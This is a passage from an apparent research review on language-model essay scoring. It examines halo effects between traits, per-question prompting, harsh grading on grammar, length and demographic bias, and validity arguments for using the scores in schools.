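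The results for individual traits are unreliable because they depend on few essays. GPT-4.1 scored 45.5 for finding weaknesses in logic, nearly double the single grader's 23.7, but it flagged only three essays, all among the 21 with that weakness. The study chose the cutoff that gave each scorer its best result on the same essays, so even random scores could have produced a result above 12. The human graders also had an advantage, because they were among the 12 whose ratings made up the reference.

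### Comparing halo in models and people

The audit of 12 models described in the previous section measured halo more directly. Sunkavalli first fitted a statistical model that predicted each score from the essay's quality, the grader's severity and the difficulty of the competency. He then measured halo as the average correlation among the prediction errors. The correlation is high if a grader that scores one competency higher than predicted tends to do the same on the other four.

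On the Brazilian essays, the models averaged 0.26, ranging from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.49 for Nova 2 Lite. Sunkavalli had planned to compare them with trained human graders on two ASAP tasks, who averaged 0.15, and had set a margin of 0.10 in advance. The models exceeded the human average by slightly more than that margin. But the models and the people had scored different essays, in different languages, with different rubrics.

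The result reversed when Sunkavalli had the models score the same ASAP essays on the same traits as the human graders and analyzed all the scores together.

| ASAP task | Models, range | Models, median | Two human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Task 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The graders' halo rose from between 0.00 and 0.26 to between 0.36 and 0.59 even though the human scores hadn't changed, so the measure depends heavily on who else is in the analysis. With 11 models and only two people, the estimate of each essay's quality is probably closer to the models' scores. A person who rates an essay higher overall than the models do will then score above the prediction on every trait, which looks like halo. This would make the second comparison unfair to people, and the first was unreliable because the essays and rubrics differed.

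Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and notes a further weakness. The second comparison came only after the first had shown more halo in the models, and the opposite result might not have prompted a recheck.

### Testing the model's internal representations

We can't tell from a model's scores whether it represents grammar and vocabulary separately before it produces a number. Huang looked for separate representations inside 25 small base models, which have no training in following instructions. The largest had about 10 billion parameters. The models scored 75 responses from BESTEP, an English test for college students in Taiwan. The test has three writing tasks and six rubric criteria.

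To find out how a model represents each criterion, Huang had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite 26 good responses so that each version was worse in one respect, such as grammar. Two trained graders independently identified the intended fault in all 104 rewrites. Huang then calculated a "grammar direction" as the difference between a model's average internal activity for the originals and for the versions with bad grammar, and did the same for the other criteria.

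On the two longer tasks, the directions were partly distinct. The direction for grammar had a similarity of −0.10 with the one for relevance of the argument and 0.49 with the one for vocabulary, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. On the short-answer task, the direction for grammar was indistinguishable from the one for spelling and punctuation, perhaps because bad grammar often produces misspelled words.

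Huang then added these directions to the model's activity while it scored the damaged responses. If the grammar direction controlled only a judgement of grammar, it should have raised the score of a response with bad grammar more than the vocabulary direction did. Five of the six directions raised scores, but the matching direction raised them by an average of only 0.007 points more than the others, less than 2% of its effect. When Huang removed the component that the directions shared, they no longer raised scores. The seven models that agreed best with human graders showed the same pattern.

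Huang concludes that the criteria share one dominant control and can't serve as separate ones. The evidence that they share a component is good, but the steering test can't rule out separate judgements because it measured the overall score, not the model's answers about individual traits. If a model judged grammar and vocabulary independently and added the two scores, raising its vocabulary judgement by one point would increase the total for an essay with bad grammar as much as raising its grammar judgement by one point. A more direct test would be to ask the model about grammar and check whether steering along the vocabulary direction changes its answer.

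Even that test would need repeating on newer models, because the systems schools would use are trained to follow instructions. That training may make their answers depend more closely on the question.

### Real overlap between writing skills

A defender of decomposed scoring can reply, with strong evidence, that the traits go together and that people don't separate them well either. In the reference scores that Bannò and colleagues used, overall quality correlated with complexity, logic and willingness to communicate at 0.98 to 0.99. A model that reproduced those rankings would have to give very similar answers about all three.

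*Differentiation of Illusory and True Halo in Writing Scores*, by Lai, Wolfe and Vickers, tested how much of the overlap comes from the graders. Four groups each scored a single trait of the same essays, a fifth group scored several traits, and a sixth gave overall scores. The group that scored several traits showed signs of illusory halo, so some of the overlap was the graders' error. But the researchers could distinguish at most two underlying qualities in the trait scores, so a rubric with six or eight traits may still divide writing more finely than the scores can support.

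If most traits measure nearly the same thing, a scorer that mixes them up loses little accuracy in the overall grade. This is a weaker defense of the trait breakdown, because the breakdown is useful only when a student's traits differ. Halo in the human scores also makes a model's mistakes harder to find. The graders in the Bannò study gave their overall score before the trait scores, so the near-perfect correlations may partly reflect that order. As with ASAP++, a model that separated the traits more sharply could then agree less with the human scores.

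### One call per question or one call for all

A simple software counterpart to Lai and colleagues' design is to ask the model each question in a separate call. Several studies have compared this with asking all the questions at once. In Lee and colleagues' study, separate conversations greatly improved an older model's agreement with human graders.

Sunkavalli tested the effect on halo, using six inexpensive models and 125 of the Brazilian essays. Asking about each of the five competencies in a separate call lowered the median halo measure from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved. If we take these figures as the correlation between errors, the formula gives an error variance for the average of 45% of s² with one call and 33% with five. That would reduce the typical error by about 14% if the individual answers didn't get worse. The test didn't establish that they stayed as accurate,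 and low halo doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model that answered at random would have no halo.

With newer models, asking about each trait separately shows no clear gain in accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, September 2026) compared asking separately with asking about all traits at once, using GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on nine sets of texts. Only two of the 27 comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. Both were on ELLIPSE, the only set of student essays, and both favored asking about all six traits at once. When asked this way, Luna exactly matched the human score 5.9 percentage points more often and Gemini 6.1 points more often, while DeepSeek did slightly worse.

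Part of that gain probably comes from less harsh grading. Luna scored the ELLIPSE traits an average of 1.28 levels too low with separate calls and 1.05 too low with a single call. With the single call, its accuracy rose from 8% to 19% on phraseology and from 13% to 31% on syntax, but fell from 45% to 33% on cohesion. Exact agreement can't show whether the model distinguished the traits better or just graded less harshly.

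Asking all the rubric questions in one call can produce different answers from asking each one separately. In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), Qwen3-32B checked chatbot responses to medical questions against up to ten yes/no criteria. Its answers in a single call matched those from separate calls 89% of the time, but all the answers matched for only 36% of the chatbot responses. Random variation doesn't explain this, because at least 98% of answers stayed the same when the model repeated a test. Changing the order of the criteria could also change an answer. The study uses the separate answers as the standard and trains models to reproduce them in one call, but the two sets of answers can agree and still be wrong.

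Feuer and colleagues also tried rating one criterion at a time. The scores changed considerably, but the ranking of the chatbots stayed the same, so separate calls don't necessarily change which work scores highest.

In the test by Rao and Callison-Burch, asking each question in a separate call required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, mainly because the model has to write out an answer to every question either way.

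None of these comparisons measured both halo and accuracy on a long list of narrow questions about essays, like the 93 that TRATES asks for one ASAP task. A developer could test for halo without human trait scores by using Huang's method of damaging one aspect of an essay at a time. If the developer removes the transitions from 50 essays, the answers about transitions should fall and the answers about grammar should stay the same. If both fall by the same amount, the model isn't answering the questions separately.

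## Systematic bias by trait, essay length and group of writers

A model that answers each rubric question separately may still be too harsh on some questions, or harsher on long essays or some students.

### Harsher scores for grammar

Kucia and colleagues measured bias for each trait on ELLIPSE and DREsS, both scored from 1 to 5. The table shows the average error (model score minus human score) of Llama-3.1-70B, their best model. The short instruction gave only the scale and the names of the traits.

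| Essay set | Trait | Short instruction | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE | Cohesion | −0.12 | −0.55 |
| ELLIPSE | Syntax | −0.48 | −0.73 |
| ELLIPSE | Vocabulary | −0.55 | −0.67 |
| ELLIPSE | Phraseology | −0.74 | −1.07 |
| ELLIPSE | Grammar | −1.04 | −0.95 |
| ELLIPSE | Conventions | −1.05 | −1.03 |
| DREsS | Language | −0.50 | −0.62 |
| DREsS | Organization | −0.24 | −0.40 |
| DREsS | Content | +0.18 | +0.02 |

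Llama scored every language trait lower than the human graders did, and grammar and conventions by about a full point. Its scores for content and organization were much closer to theirs. Newer models can be just as harsh. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, GPT-5.6 Luna also scored the ELLIPSE traits more than a point too low.

Kucia and colleagues suggest that human graders forgive errors when the message is clear. The instruction to the models also didn't include the writers' age or first language, so the models may have graded English learners by a native speaker's standard. Adding these details to the instruction would be an easy way to test this.

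### How many essays reveal a bias

Kucia and colleagues also calculated how few human-scored essays are enough to detect a bias:

1. Take five essays and calculate the model's error on each.
2. Draw 10,000 random samples of five from these errors, with replacement, and average each sample.
3. Find the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.
4. If the range includes zero, add five essays and repeat. Otherwise, stop.

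On ELLIPSE, five essays were enough for at least 90% of the combinations of model, trait, instruction and data subset, and no combination needed more than 85. Small biases took far more. With the full rubric, Llama's average error on ASAP 2.0 was only −0.05, and detecting it took 515 essays in one subset and 1,460 in the other. A standard approximation gives similar results:

essays needed ≈ (1.96 × standard deviation of the errors / average error)²

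The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.63 for grammar and 0.86 for the ASAP 2.0 scores. The formula then gives two essays for grammar and about 1,100 for ASAP 2.0.

But measuring a bias precisely takes many more essays than detecting it. With five essays, the estimate for grammar could be off by about 0.8 points in either direction. Replacing the average error in the formula with the margin a teacher will accept gives about 25 essays for a margin of 0.25 points and 150 for 0.1. Stopping as soon as the range excludes zero also makes the smallest essay counts optimistic, because the scores on five essays can all be off in the same direction by luck.

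### Correcting with a fixed offset

Kucia and colleagues propose estimating each bias from a small human-scored sample and adjusting the model's scores to offset it. For grammar, this would mean adding about one point. QWK on grammar would then rise from 0.20 to about 0.49, estimated the same way as the corrected figures in the benchmark comparison. On cohesion, where Llama had little bias, QWK would rise only from 0.57 to 0.58.

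An offset doesn't help the model distinguish strong essays from weak ones. Llama's grammar scores were less spread out than the human scores and only loosely related to them. After the correction, essays that the graders placed one point above average would still score about 0.6 points too low, and those one point below average about 0.6 too high. Some of that gap comes from random error in the human scores, which no correction can remove.

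Like overall severity, the offset depends on the instruction. Cohesion scores need an extra 0.12 points with the short instruction but 0.55 with the full rubric.

A regression fitted to human scores corrects the average grade, but the model's answers to individual rubric questions remain too harsh. A student could therefore get a fair grade along with a report that exaggerates their grammar problems. Correcting each answer separately would fix the report.

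### Long essays and short ones

Nguyen and colleagues sorted their ASAP essays into four groups by length and expressed each model's average error as a share of the scoring range. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and scoring method, the error became less positive or more negative as essays got longer. When Qwen2.5-1.5B gave one overall score, it scored the shortest essays too high by 22% of the range and the longest too low by 7%. With rescaled trait scores, its error ranged only from +8% to +3%, SmolLM2's was nearly constant at −8%, and Qwen2.5-3B still scored essays of every length too low.

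This pattern could arise even if the models didn't penalize long essays. If a model gave every essay the same score, its error would still fall with length, because human scores rise with length. Rescaling, which Nguyen and colleagues applied only to the trait scores, spreads the scores out and can flatten the slope without improving the model's judgement.

Larger, newer models show the same pattern. Rangel and Davalos found that all 18 open models they tested on ASAP 2.0 scored essays lower, relative to human scores, as length increased. The median model scored the shortest fifth of the essays (up to 234 words) 0.52 points too high and the longest fifth (478 words or more) 0.78 points too low. Average human scores rose by 2.2 points between these groups, while the model's rose by about 0.9. On 36 essays, at least two-thirds of the models missed the human score by two or more points. The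 24 essays they scored too low had a median length of 674 words, and the 12 they scored too high had a median of 236.

Models that judge other kinds of text often have the opposite bias. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which large models favored longer chatbot responses, and *MMReview* (2025) reports that models reviewing scientific papers tended to score longer papers higher, which didn't match human reviewers. Length may mean something different in school essays, where longer texts often contain more developed ideas.

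Even among student essays, the direction depends on the essay set. Kucia and colleagues calculated how strongly scores correlated with word count.

| Essay set | Human scores | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, overall score | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS, trait scores | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE, trait scores | 0.18 | 0.33 |

On ASAP 2.0, Llama's scores correlated less strongly with essay length than the graders' scores did, but on ELLIPSE they correlated more strongly. Kucia and colleagues interpret the ASAP 2.0 result as a sign that the model kept to the rubric while people confused length with quality. But random error in a model's scores also weakens their correlation with length, so a lower correlation isn't necessarily better.

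*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) describes a simple test that a school could run on essays. It fits the line

model score − human score = a + b × length

with length in standard deviations. A positive b means that the model rewards length more than people do. The tutorial applies the test to simulated ratings of short requests written by language learners, with a length bias deliberately built in. The test found a slope of 0.23 points per standard deviation, although earlier checks of consistency and agreement had missed the bias.

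This test assumes that human graders give the right amount of credit for length. If they give too much, a fair model will appear to penalize long essays. A formula fitted to their scores that includes word count, as in TRATES, will give the same excess credit.

### Differences between groups of writers

Two groups can have different average scores because a scorer treats them differently or because their essays differ in quality. Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, had GPT-4o score about 5,200 unpublished ASAP 2.0 essays. Black students scored 0.71 standard deviations below Asian students on average. The gap was 0.38 between students with and without economic disadvantage, 0.34 between English learners and other students, and 0.08 between boys and girls. Human scores showed similar patterns, so these gaps alone don't show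 whether GPT-4o was biased.

Comparing the model's error across groups is more informative but can still mislead. Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of the Educational Testing Service had GPT-4o score 13,121 essays in 2024, according to The Hechinger Report. It scored white, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 points below the human graders, but Asian American students 1.1 points below. Asian American students also had the highest human scores, averaging 4.3 compared with 3.7 overall. Suppose GPT-4o had followed one rule for everyone:

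model score = 2.8 + 0.67 × (human score − 3.7)

The average essay would get a 2.8, as in the experiment. Asian American students would average 3.2, the same as GPT-4o gave them. A scorer that avoids high scores could therefore produce the extra penalty without treating equally good essays differently. GPT-4o did avoid high scores, giving only three 6s where people gave 732. This doesn't establish what caused the extra penalty, but whatever the cause, strong writers get lower scores from GPT-4o than from people.

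*Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025) also compared errors by race (Asian or non-Asian) and by age. Seven of eight models showed little difference overall, although several had disparities of up to 5% on two types of essay. As in the GPT-4o study, differences in essay quality between the groups can hide a bias or create the appearance of one.

### Comparing essays with the same human score

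Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) controlled for the human score in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*. They had GPT-4o score 5,592 essays from PERSUADE, a public collection that ASAP 2.0 extends, and, in separate sessions, guess each writer's gender and first language. Gender made almost no difference to its scoring errors. Among writers whose language background it guessed correctly, its typical error was 0.21 points larger for non-native speakers than for native speakers. With the human score controlled for, first language explained about 9% of the variation in its errors on these essays. First language had no significant effect among the other writers.

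Recognizing that writers were non-native may not have caused GPT-4o's larger errors. The non-native writers it identified correctly probably made more of the mistakes typical of learners, and those mistakes could have affected its scores directly. Its guesses were also right only about 82% of the time on average across the six writing tasks, while always guessing "native" would have been right 92% of the time. Only 561 of the writers were non-native, and 374 of them wrote on the same topic.

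In *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, Kwako and Ormerod (2024) trained XLNet, a neural network similar to BERT, on human scores from PERSUADE and tested it on 10,356 other essays. They weighted the essays so that the groups they compared had the same distribution of human scores. The table shows the remaining differences in XLNet's scores.

| Comparison | Difference, standard deviations |
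|---|---|
| Girls minus boys | +0.06 |
| Black minus white students | −0.07 |
| Hispanic minus white students | −0.06 |
| Asian minus white students | +0.07 |
| Economically disadvantaged minus other students | −0.10 |
| English learners minus other students | −0.10 |
| Students with a disability minus other students | −0.07 |

Kwako and Ormerod found clear evidence for only the first two differences. Both go in the same direction as the gaps in the human scores, so XLNet slightly widened those gaps.

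Matching on human scores doesn't fully match on quality, because those scores contain random error. A student from a higher-scoring group who gets a 3 is more likely to have been unlucky than one from a lower-scoring group. If both groups' scores are equally reliable,

quality gap at the same human score = (1 − reliability) × overall quality gap

The average of two PERSUADE graders has a reliability of about 0.85. If two groups' true averages differ by half a standard deviation, a gap of about 0.07 remains between the groups among essays with the same score. Even a fair scorer would then show a difference about as large as those in the table, so the matched comparison can't establish whether XLNet was biased.

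The problem is worse when human scores are coarse. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) tested Google's Gemma-3-27B, further trained on 480 scored essays, on all 12,100 essays in TOEFL11. The collection has 1,100 essays from speakers of each of 11 languages, but its public human scores are only low, medium and high. Within the same band, Gemma scored essays by speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish 0.21 to 0.33 points higher than essays by speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean, on a scale from 0 to 5. Among essays that people rated low, it placed 52% of the European group's in a higher band, compared with 34% of the East Asian group's.

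Gayed considers two explanations. The model may be biased, or the European writers may be closer to the top of each band. The published figures fit the second explanation well. People rated 61% of German speakers' essays high, and the model gave German speakers the largest bonus. People rated only 17% of Japanese speakers' essays high, and the model gave Japanese speakers one of the two largest penalties. Across the 11 languages, the rank correlation between the share of high essays and the model's bonus or penalty is 0.96. Groups that write better overall probably also write better within each band. The pattern doesn't exclude bias, though, and comparing exact human scores would be a stronger test.

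### Changing the style but not the content

Giving a model two versions of the same text can avoid the problem of unequal essays. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 20 short essays and rewrote each in three ways, keeping the content the same. They told the models to grade only the content and ignore language and style. The table shows how many points each rewrite lost on a 1-to-10 scale.

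| Rewrite | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six penalties were statistically significant, so a teacher can't rely on an instruction to ignore style. Most differences were small in mathematics and programming, where answers are easier to check. The researchers wrote all the texts themselves, and human graders didn't score the rewrites separately. Slang may have made some arguments less clear or persuasive, and then people might have lowered their scores too.

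Evidence on dialect comes mainly from outside essay scoring. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which predict the responses people will prefer. These models matched human preferences about 4% less often on texts in African American Language than on texts in mainstream white English, and they frequently scored the mainstream versions higher. An essay scorer could have a similar bias, but that would need to be tested on student writing.

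### How sub-questions can reduce or hide group bias

When the grade is a weighted sum of the answers, a developer can trace a difference between groups to particular questions. Each question contributes its weight times the gap between the two groups' average answers on equally good essays. If a model rates the formal style of one group's essays half a level too low, and that question has a weight of 0.3, the group's average grade falls by 0.15 points. A reviewer can then reduce the question's weight or remove the question, which isn't possible with a single overall score.

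Removing the question may not remove the bias. If the model also rates essays in nonstandard English lower on clarity and vocabulary, refitting the regression can shift the removed question's weight to those questions. The reviewer also has to decide whether the rubric is meant to measure formal style. If it is, some of the difference may be legitimate.

The choice of questions can also create a bias. Five of the six ELLIPSE traits concern language, so a plain average gives language five-sixths of the weight. A student with strong ideas and nonnative phrasing would lose points for the phrasing on several traits. A grader who gives one overall score could let the ideas count for more.

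Fitting the weights to human scores can build the graders' bias into the formula. Suppose graders take 0.4 points off essays in a particular dialect, and the model rates the style of those essays exactly one level lower. If style has no other effect on the human scores, the regression will give it a weight of 0.4. The formula will then reproduce the unfair penalty exactly and appear perfectly accurate. Kwako and Ormerod point out that we can't tell from human scores alone whether a difference between groups reflects the graders' bias or the students' writing. With a readable formula, a reviewer can at least ask why style counts for so much.

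The choice of training essays also affects bias. Yang and colleagues report that in an earlier comparison of nine scorers, *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (2024), those trained on a single topic tended to show more bias by economic background than those trained across topics. Badola, Zhang and Li found in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-generated Texts* that adding model-written essays for underrepresented racial groups to the training data can reduce bias. But neither approach removes a penalty that graders apply on every topic.

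As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of group bias in a model's answers to essay sub-questions. Lee and colleagues warn that their trait-based method might favor some groups, and note that ASAP lacks the demographic data needed to check. The credit-risk experiment by Butler and colleagues offers limited, indirect evidence. Its yes/no features avoided the model's tendency to label most safe applicants as risky, but the experiment compared risk classes, not groups of people.

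Researchers could run a first test on ELLIPSE, because it records students' gender, race and economic status, and TRATES has already answered its sub-questions for these essays. Teachers would need to answer the same questions without knowing who wrote each essay, so that researchers could compare the model's errors across groups.

Such a test needs far more essays than detecting overall harshness. If the errors vary as much as Llama's did on grammar, an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-point difference between two groups requires about 155 essays from each. Testing many questions at once would require more. A teacher could learn from one class that a model is too harsh on grammar, but only a school system or testing organization is likely to have enough essays to tell whether it is harsher on some groups of students than on others.

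## Validity and evidence from real grading

A scorer can agree with human graders and treat different groups of writers alike, yet still be unfit for the decision a school bases on its scores. A validity argument sets out the evidence that a score supports a particular use. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional organizations publish jointly, treat validity as a property of how people interpret and use scores, not of the test or the software. The same scores might be valid for choosing which comments to show on a draft but not for deciding who graduates.

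### What the argument has to cover

Williamson, Xi and Breyer wrote the best-known guidelines for automated scoring, *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, at the Educational Testing Service in 2012. The guidelines call for five kinds of evidence, and the right-hand column of the table applies them to decomposed scoring.

| Evidence | What to check in a decomposed scorer |
|---|---|
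| The scorer fits the purpose of the test | Do the sub-questions cover the skill, and nothing else? |
| Its scores agree with human scores | Do the separate answers match people's answers, as well as the grade? |
| Its scores relate to independent measures | Does the grade predict course grades better than it predicts typing speed? |
| Its scores generalize to other tasks and test forms | Do the same questions and weights work on a new writing task? |
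| Its use has acceptable effects on students, including subgroups | Do students write better, or only learn which phrases earn a good answer? |

Most research covers only the second row. *An Early Review of Generative Language Models in Automated Writing Evaluation* (He, 2025) examines 29 studies of essay scoring and 14 of feedback, and concludes that fairness and validity remain largely unaddressed.

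Judging a grading system only by its agreement with human scores can reward irrelevant features. In the 2012 ASAP contest, the sixth-placed entrant used a program that counted commas because commas predicted the human scores well. A question about transitions has a much clearer connection to good writing, but only if the model's answer depends on the transitions. The evidence on halo effects gives reason to check that it does. The human scores need checking too, because graders can agree closely by all taking the same shortcut, such as favoring long essays.

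Existing scoring software needs new training and validation for each test question, according to the Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring*. TRATES is meant to avoid this, but its results on ELLIPSE varied so much between writing tasks that a good average doesn't guarantee good scoring on a new task.

Many schools already keep the records needed to compare grades with independent measures. *Automated Essay Scoring and the Search for Valid Writing Assessment* describes several such measures at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, including course grades, writing samples that students had 48 hours to complete, and portfolios that people scored with both holistic and analytic rubrics. A college could check whether a decomposed grade predicts the portfolio score better than word count does. If it doesn't, the sub-questions add little to a placement decision,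 even if they predict the score on a single essay well. None of the studies of decomposed essay scorers discussed so far made this comparison.

The last row matters more for decomposed scoring because students can read the questions. A student who learns that the conclusion counts may write a better one, or may just add a sentence beginning "In conclusion." A developer could test for this by adding empty signposts to existing essays and checking whether the model's answers become more favorable. If they do, publishing the questions would teach students how to raise their scores without improving their essays.

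### The case for judging the whole essay

Sub-questions written from a rubric can't cover what the rubric leaves out. A rubric for argument may not mention humor, originality or an unusual structure that works. Supporters of holistic scoring also object that an essay's quality depends on how its parts work together, so even a complete list of parts would miss something.

Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), in *The black box of AI assessment*, give an example of how making an assessment more precise can make it less valid. Different markers would agree almost perfectly on a ten-word spelling test, but they would learn little from it about a student's writing as a whole. Christodoulou and Wheadon's organization, No More Marking, uses comparative judgement. Judges decide which of two pieces of writing is better, without having to score separate traits, and a statistical model turns many such decisions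 into a scale.

The problem for a decomposed scorer is clearest when the answers to two questions depend on each other. Suppose graders reward students who answer an objection to their position but penalize those who raise one and leave it unanswered. The essays and scores here are illustrative.

| Essay | Raises an objection? | Answers it? | Holistic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no (0) | no (0) | 2 |
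| B | yes (1) | no (0) | 1 |
| C | yes (1) | yes (1) | 3 |

The following formula reproduces all three scores:

score = 2 − 1 × raises + 2 × answers

But a student who reads the weights could conclude that it is best not to mention objections. If the developer forbids negative weights, as Bruno and Becker did, the best-fitting formula gives A and B the same score, 1.5. Adding a question about how well the essay handles objections would solve the problem, but somebody has to foresee the need for it. A holistic grader can respond to such combinations without listing them in advance.

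One good reply to this argument is that a holistic grader can weigh the parts sensibly but can also weigh them differently from the next grader, and nobody can see which happened. Another is that holistic scores do not necessarily reflect subtle reading. On ASAP 2.0, essay length alone predicted holistic scores fairly well, and graders in the Pearson study sometimes agreed more on narrow questions than on a broader score.

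A scorer can also combine the two approaches by including the model's overall rating among the features. The formula then shows how much of the grade comes from the general impression. If adding that rating greatly improves predictions on new essays, the narrow questions are probably missing something graders care about. Part of the improvement could come from averaging in another rating, so a fair test would compare it with the improvement from adding one more narrow question.

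### What drives a model's overall score

Direct scoring avoids splitting the essay into parts but leaves the model's priorities unknown. Mathew, Taher and colleagues tried to infer those priorities in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (March 2026). They gave six unmodified models the writing task, the rubric and the essay, and asked for a score with an explanation. They used 1,783 essays from the first ASAP task, 1,569 from the seventh and 1,917 from the Korean classrooms in DREsS.

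The models agreed poorly with human graders. None exceeded a QWK of 0.30 on the two ASAP tasks, where two human graders reached 0.72, and the best result on DREsS was 0.34. Part of the problem was calibration, since Llama 3 70B's scores on the first ASAP task had a correlation of 0.57 with the human scores but a QWK of only 0.30. Telling the models the students' grade level or including two scored examples sometimes helped.

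To find out what the scores depended on, Mathew and colleagues used software to count the sentences in each explanation that praised or criticized each trait. They then trained a set of decision trees to predict the model's overall score from those counts, and used SHAP to measure each count's influence. The table adds the published values for praise and criticism on the seventh ASAP task and shows them as shares of the total.

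| Trait | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 19% | 44% | 32% |
| Organization | 28% | 28% | 22% |
| Style | 28% | 13% | 33% |
| Conventions | 25% | 15% | 13% |

GPT-3.5's scores depended mainly on criticism, especially of conventions and style, while praise for ideas had by far the most influence on GPT-4.1's. All three models used the same rubric, so a school that switched between them would in effect unintentionally change its grading priorities.

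The method connects the scores to the models' own comments rather than to the essays, which is an important weakness. Essays that received more praise got higher scores and those that received more criticism got lower ones, which is reassuring for a teacher who wants comments that fit the grade. But a model could form a general impression first and then write comments to match. Changing one quality of an essay at a time, as Huang did, would better test what drives the score.

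Mathew and colleagues also read the essays where the models and human graders disagreed most. The models often gave some credit to short, undeveloped essays for addressing the question, and marked down well-developed essays for small errors that the human graders had overlooked. Every essay with the top human score contained at least one error that a grammar checker flagged, most often in spelling. The researchers suggest that the models apply the rubric more literally, but note that existing essay sets aren't enough to test this.

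These results don't describe the best models of late 2026. The newest OpenAI model in the study was GPT-5 mini, and newer Claude models came close to human agreement in Rangel and Davalos's small test.

### Building validity into the instruction

Test developers use evidence-centered design to plan a validity argument before they write a test. They specify the skill they want to make a claim about (the student model), what in a student's work counts as evidence of it (the evidence model), and the task that will produce that evidence (the task model). Xiong, Tang and colleagues applied this method to the instruction for a scoring model in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026).

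Their instruction for grading sixth-grade stories defines the skill as narrative writing based on a source text, then provides the source text, the assignment and the rubric, which serves as the rules of evidence. The model must identify relevant features of the story, match them to a score level and explain the match. It must also consider other explanations for what it observed. For example, a story may look accomplished because the student copied it, and a longer story should score higher only if the extra text contains more of what the rubric describes.

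Xiong and colleagues tested this with GPT-OSS 120B on 1,500 stories, 500 each from grades 6, 7 and 8, scored from 0 to 4. They compared three ordinary instructions with versions based on evidence-centered design. The table shows QWK with the human scores before and after the redesign.

| Type of instruction | Grade 6 | Grade 7 | Grade 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment and rubric | 0.626 → 0.679 | 0.635 → 0.727 | 0.639 → 0.706 |
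| With five scored examples | 0.700 → 0.814 | 0.691 → 0.845 | 0.710 → 0.886 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 0.500 → 0.654 | 0.524 → 0.622 | 0.547 → 0.671 |

The redesign improved all nine results, most clearly when the instruction included examples. All the instructions led the model to give too many 2s, so some of the gain came from giving fewer middle scores. But the model also ranked the stories better. With examples, the rank correlation rose from 0.75–0.76 to 0.83–0.89. The two human graders still agreed with each other much more closely, with a QWK of 0.94–0.96.

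The experiment can't show that the theory itself caused the improvement, because the redesigned instruction also contained more information. Each of its examples came with an analysis of why it earned its score, while the ordinary version gave only the score. A fairer comparison would add the same analyses to an ordinary instruction.

The ordinary step-by-step instruction was to consider clarity, development, organization and language in turn before giving one score. Agreement was lower than with the plain rubric in every grade, and the model gave a 2 to about 59% of the stories, while people gave a 2 to 20%. Working through general traits of good writing evidently doesn't help by itself. This is a reason for caution about decomposed scoring, but the evidence is indirect because the model chose the final score itself and no formula combined its judgements.

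Evidence-centered design fits decomposed scoring well. It separates the rules for finding evidence from the measurement model, which is the rule for combining it. In a decomposed scorer, the sub-questions find the evidence and the formula combines it, so a reviewer can examine each separately. Xiong and colleagues asked for one overall score, so they had nothing to combine. They describe the model's written reasons as an auditable record, but those reasons are open to Kim and colleagues' objection that such reasons may not have determined the score. Xiong and colleagues' framework also calls for checks across groups of students, but their experiment included none.

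### Taking away the context and the human

*LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning*, presented at the April 2026 meeting of the American Educational Research Association, reported that a scoring procedure can fail badly outside the conditions in which it was tested. GPT-4o scored middle and high school students' written evaluations of scientific evidence. With a rubric, example answers, repeated scoring and a person supervising, its kappa with human scores was between 0.731 and 0.754 in three batches. When the researchers removed the human oversight and the context in the instruction, kappa fell to −0.051, no better than chance.

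The researchers removed the context and the supervisor at the same time, so it's unclear which mattered more. The model may have needed the context to understand the answers, or the supervisor may have been catching its mistakes. The higher figure is evidence only for the complete procedure, so a school that copied the rubric into a chatbot and graded without supervision couldn't rely on it. The supervised procedure still took fewer hours than human scoring, although typing up the students' work used some of the time saved.

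### What testing programs and schools use now

Automated scoring is routine on some American state tests. ClassCloud, an education software vendor, reports that a New Jersey state official said machines alone had scored about 90% of essays on the state's tests the previous year. Texas has used an automated engine to score written answers on its STAAR exams since December 2023, and people review about a quarter of the scores.

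Texas's scoring engine differs from generative AI such as ChatGPT in that it was built to reproduce human scores on thousands of answers. Texas officials instead distinguish the engine by saying that it doesn't learn from one answer to the next, but grading an essay doesn't change a chatbot's underlying model either. Texas Education Agency staff evaluated the combined human and machine scoring in 2024 with measures that included exact agreement and QWK.

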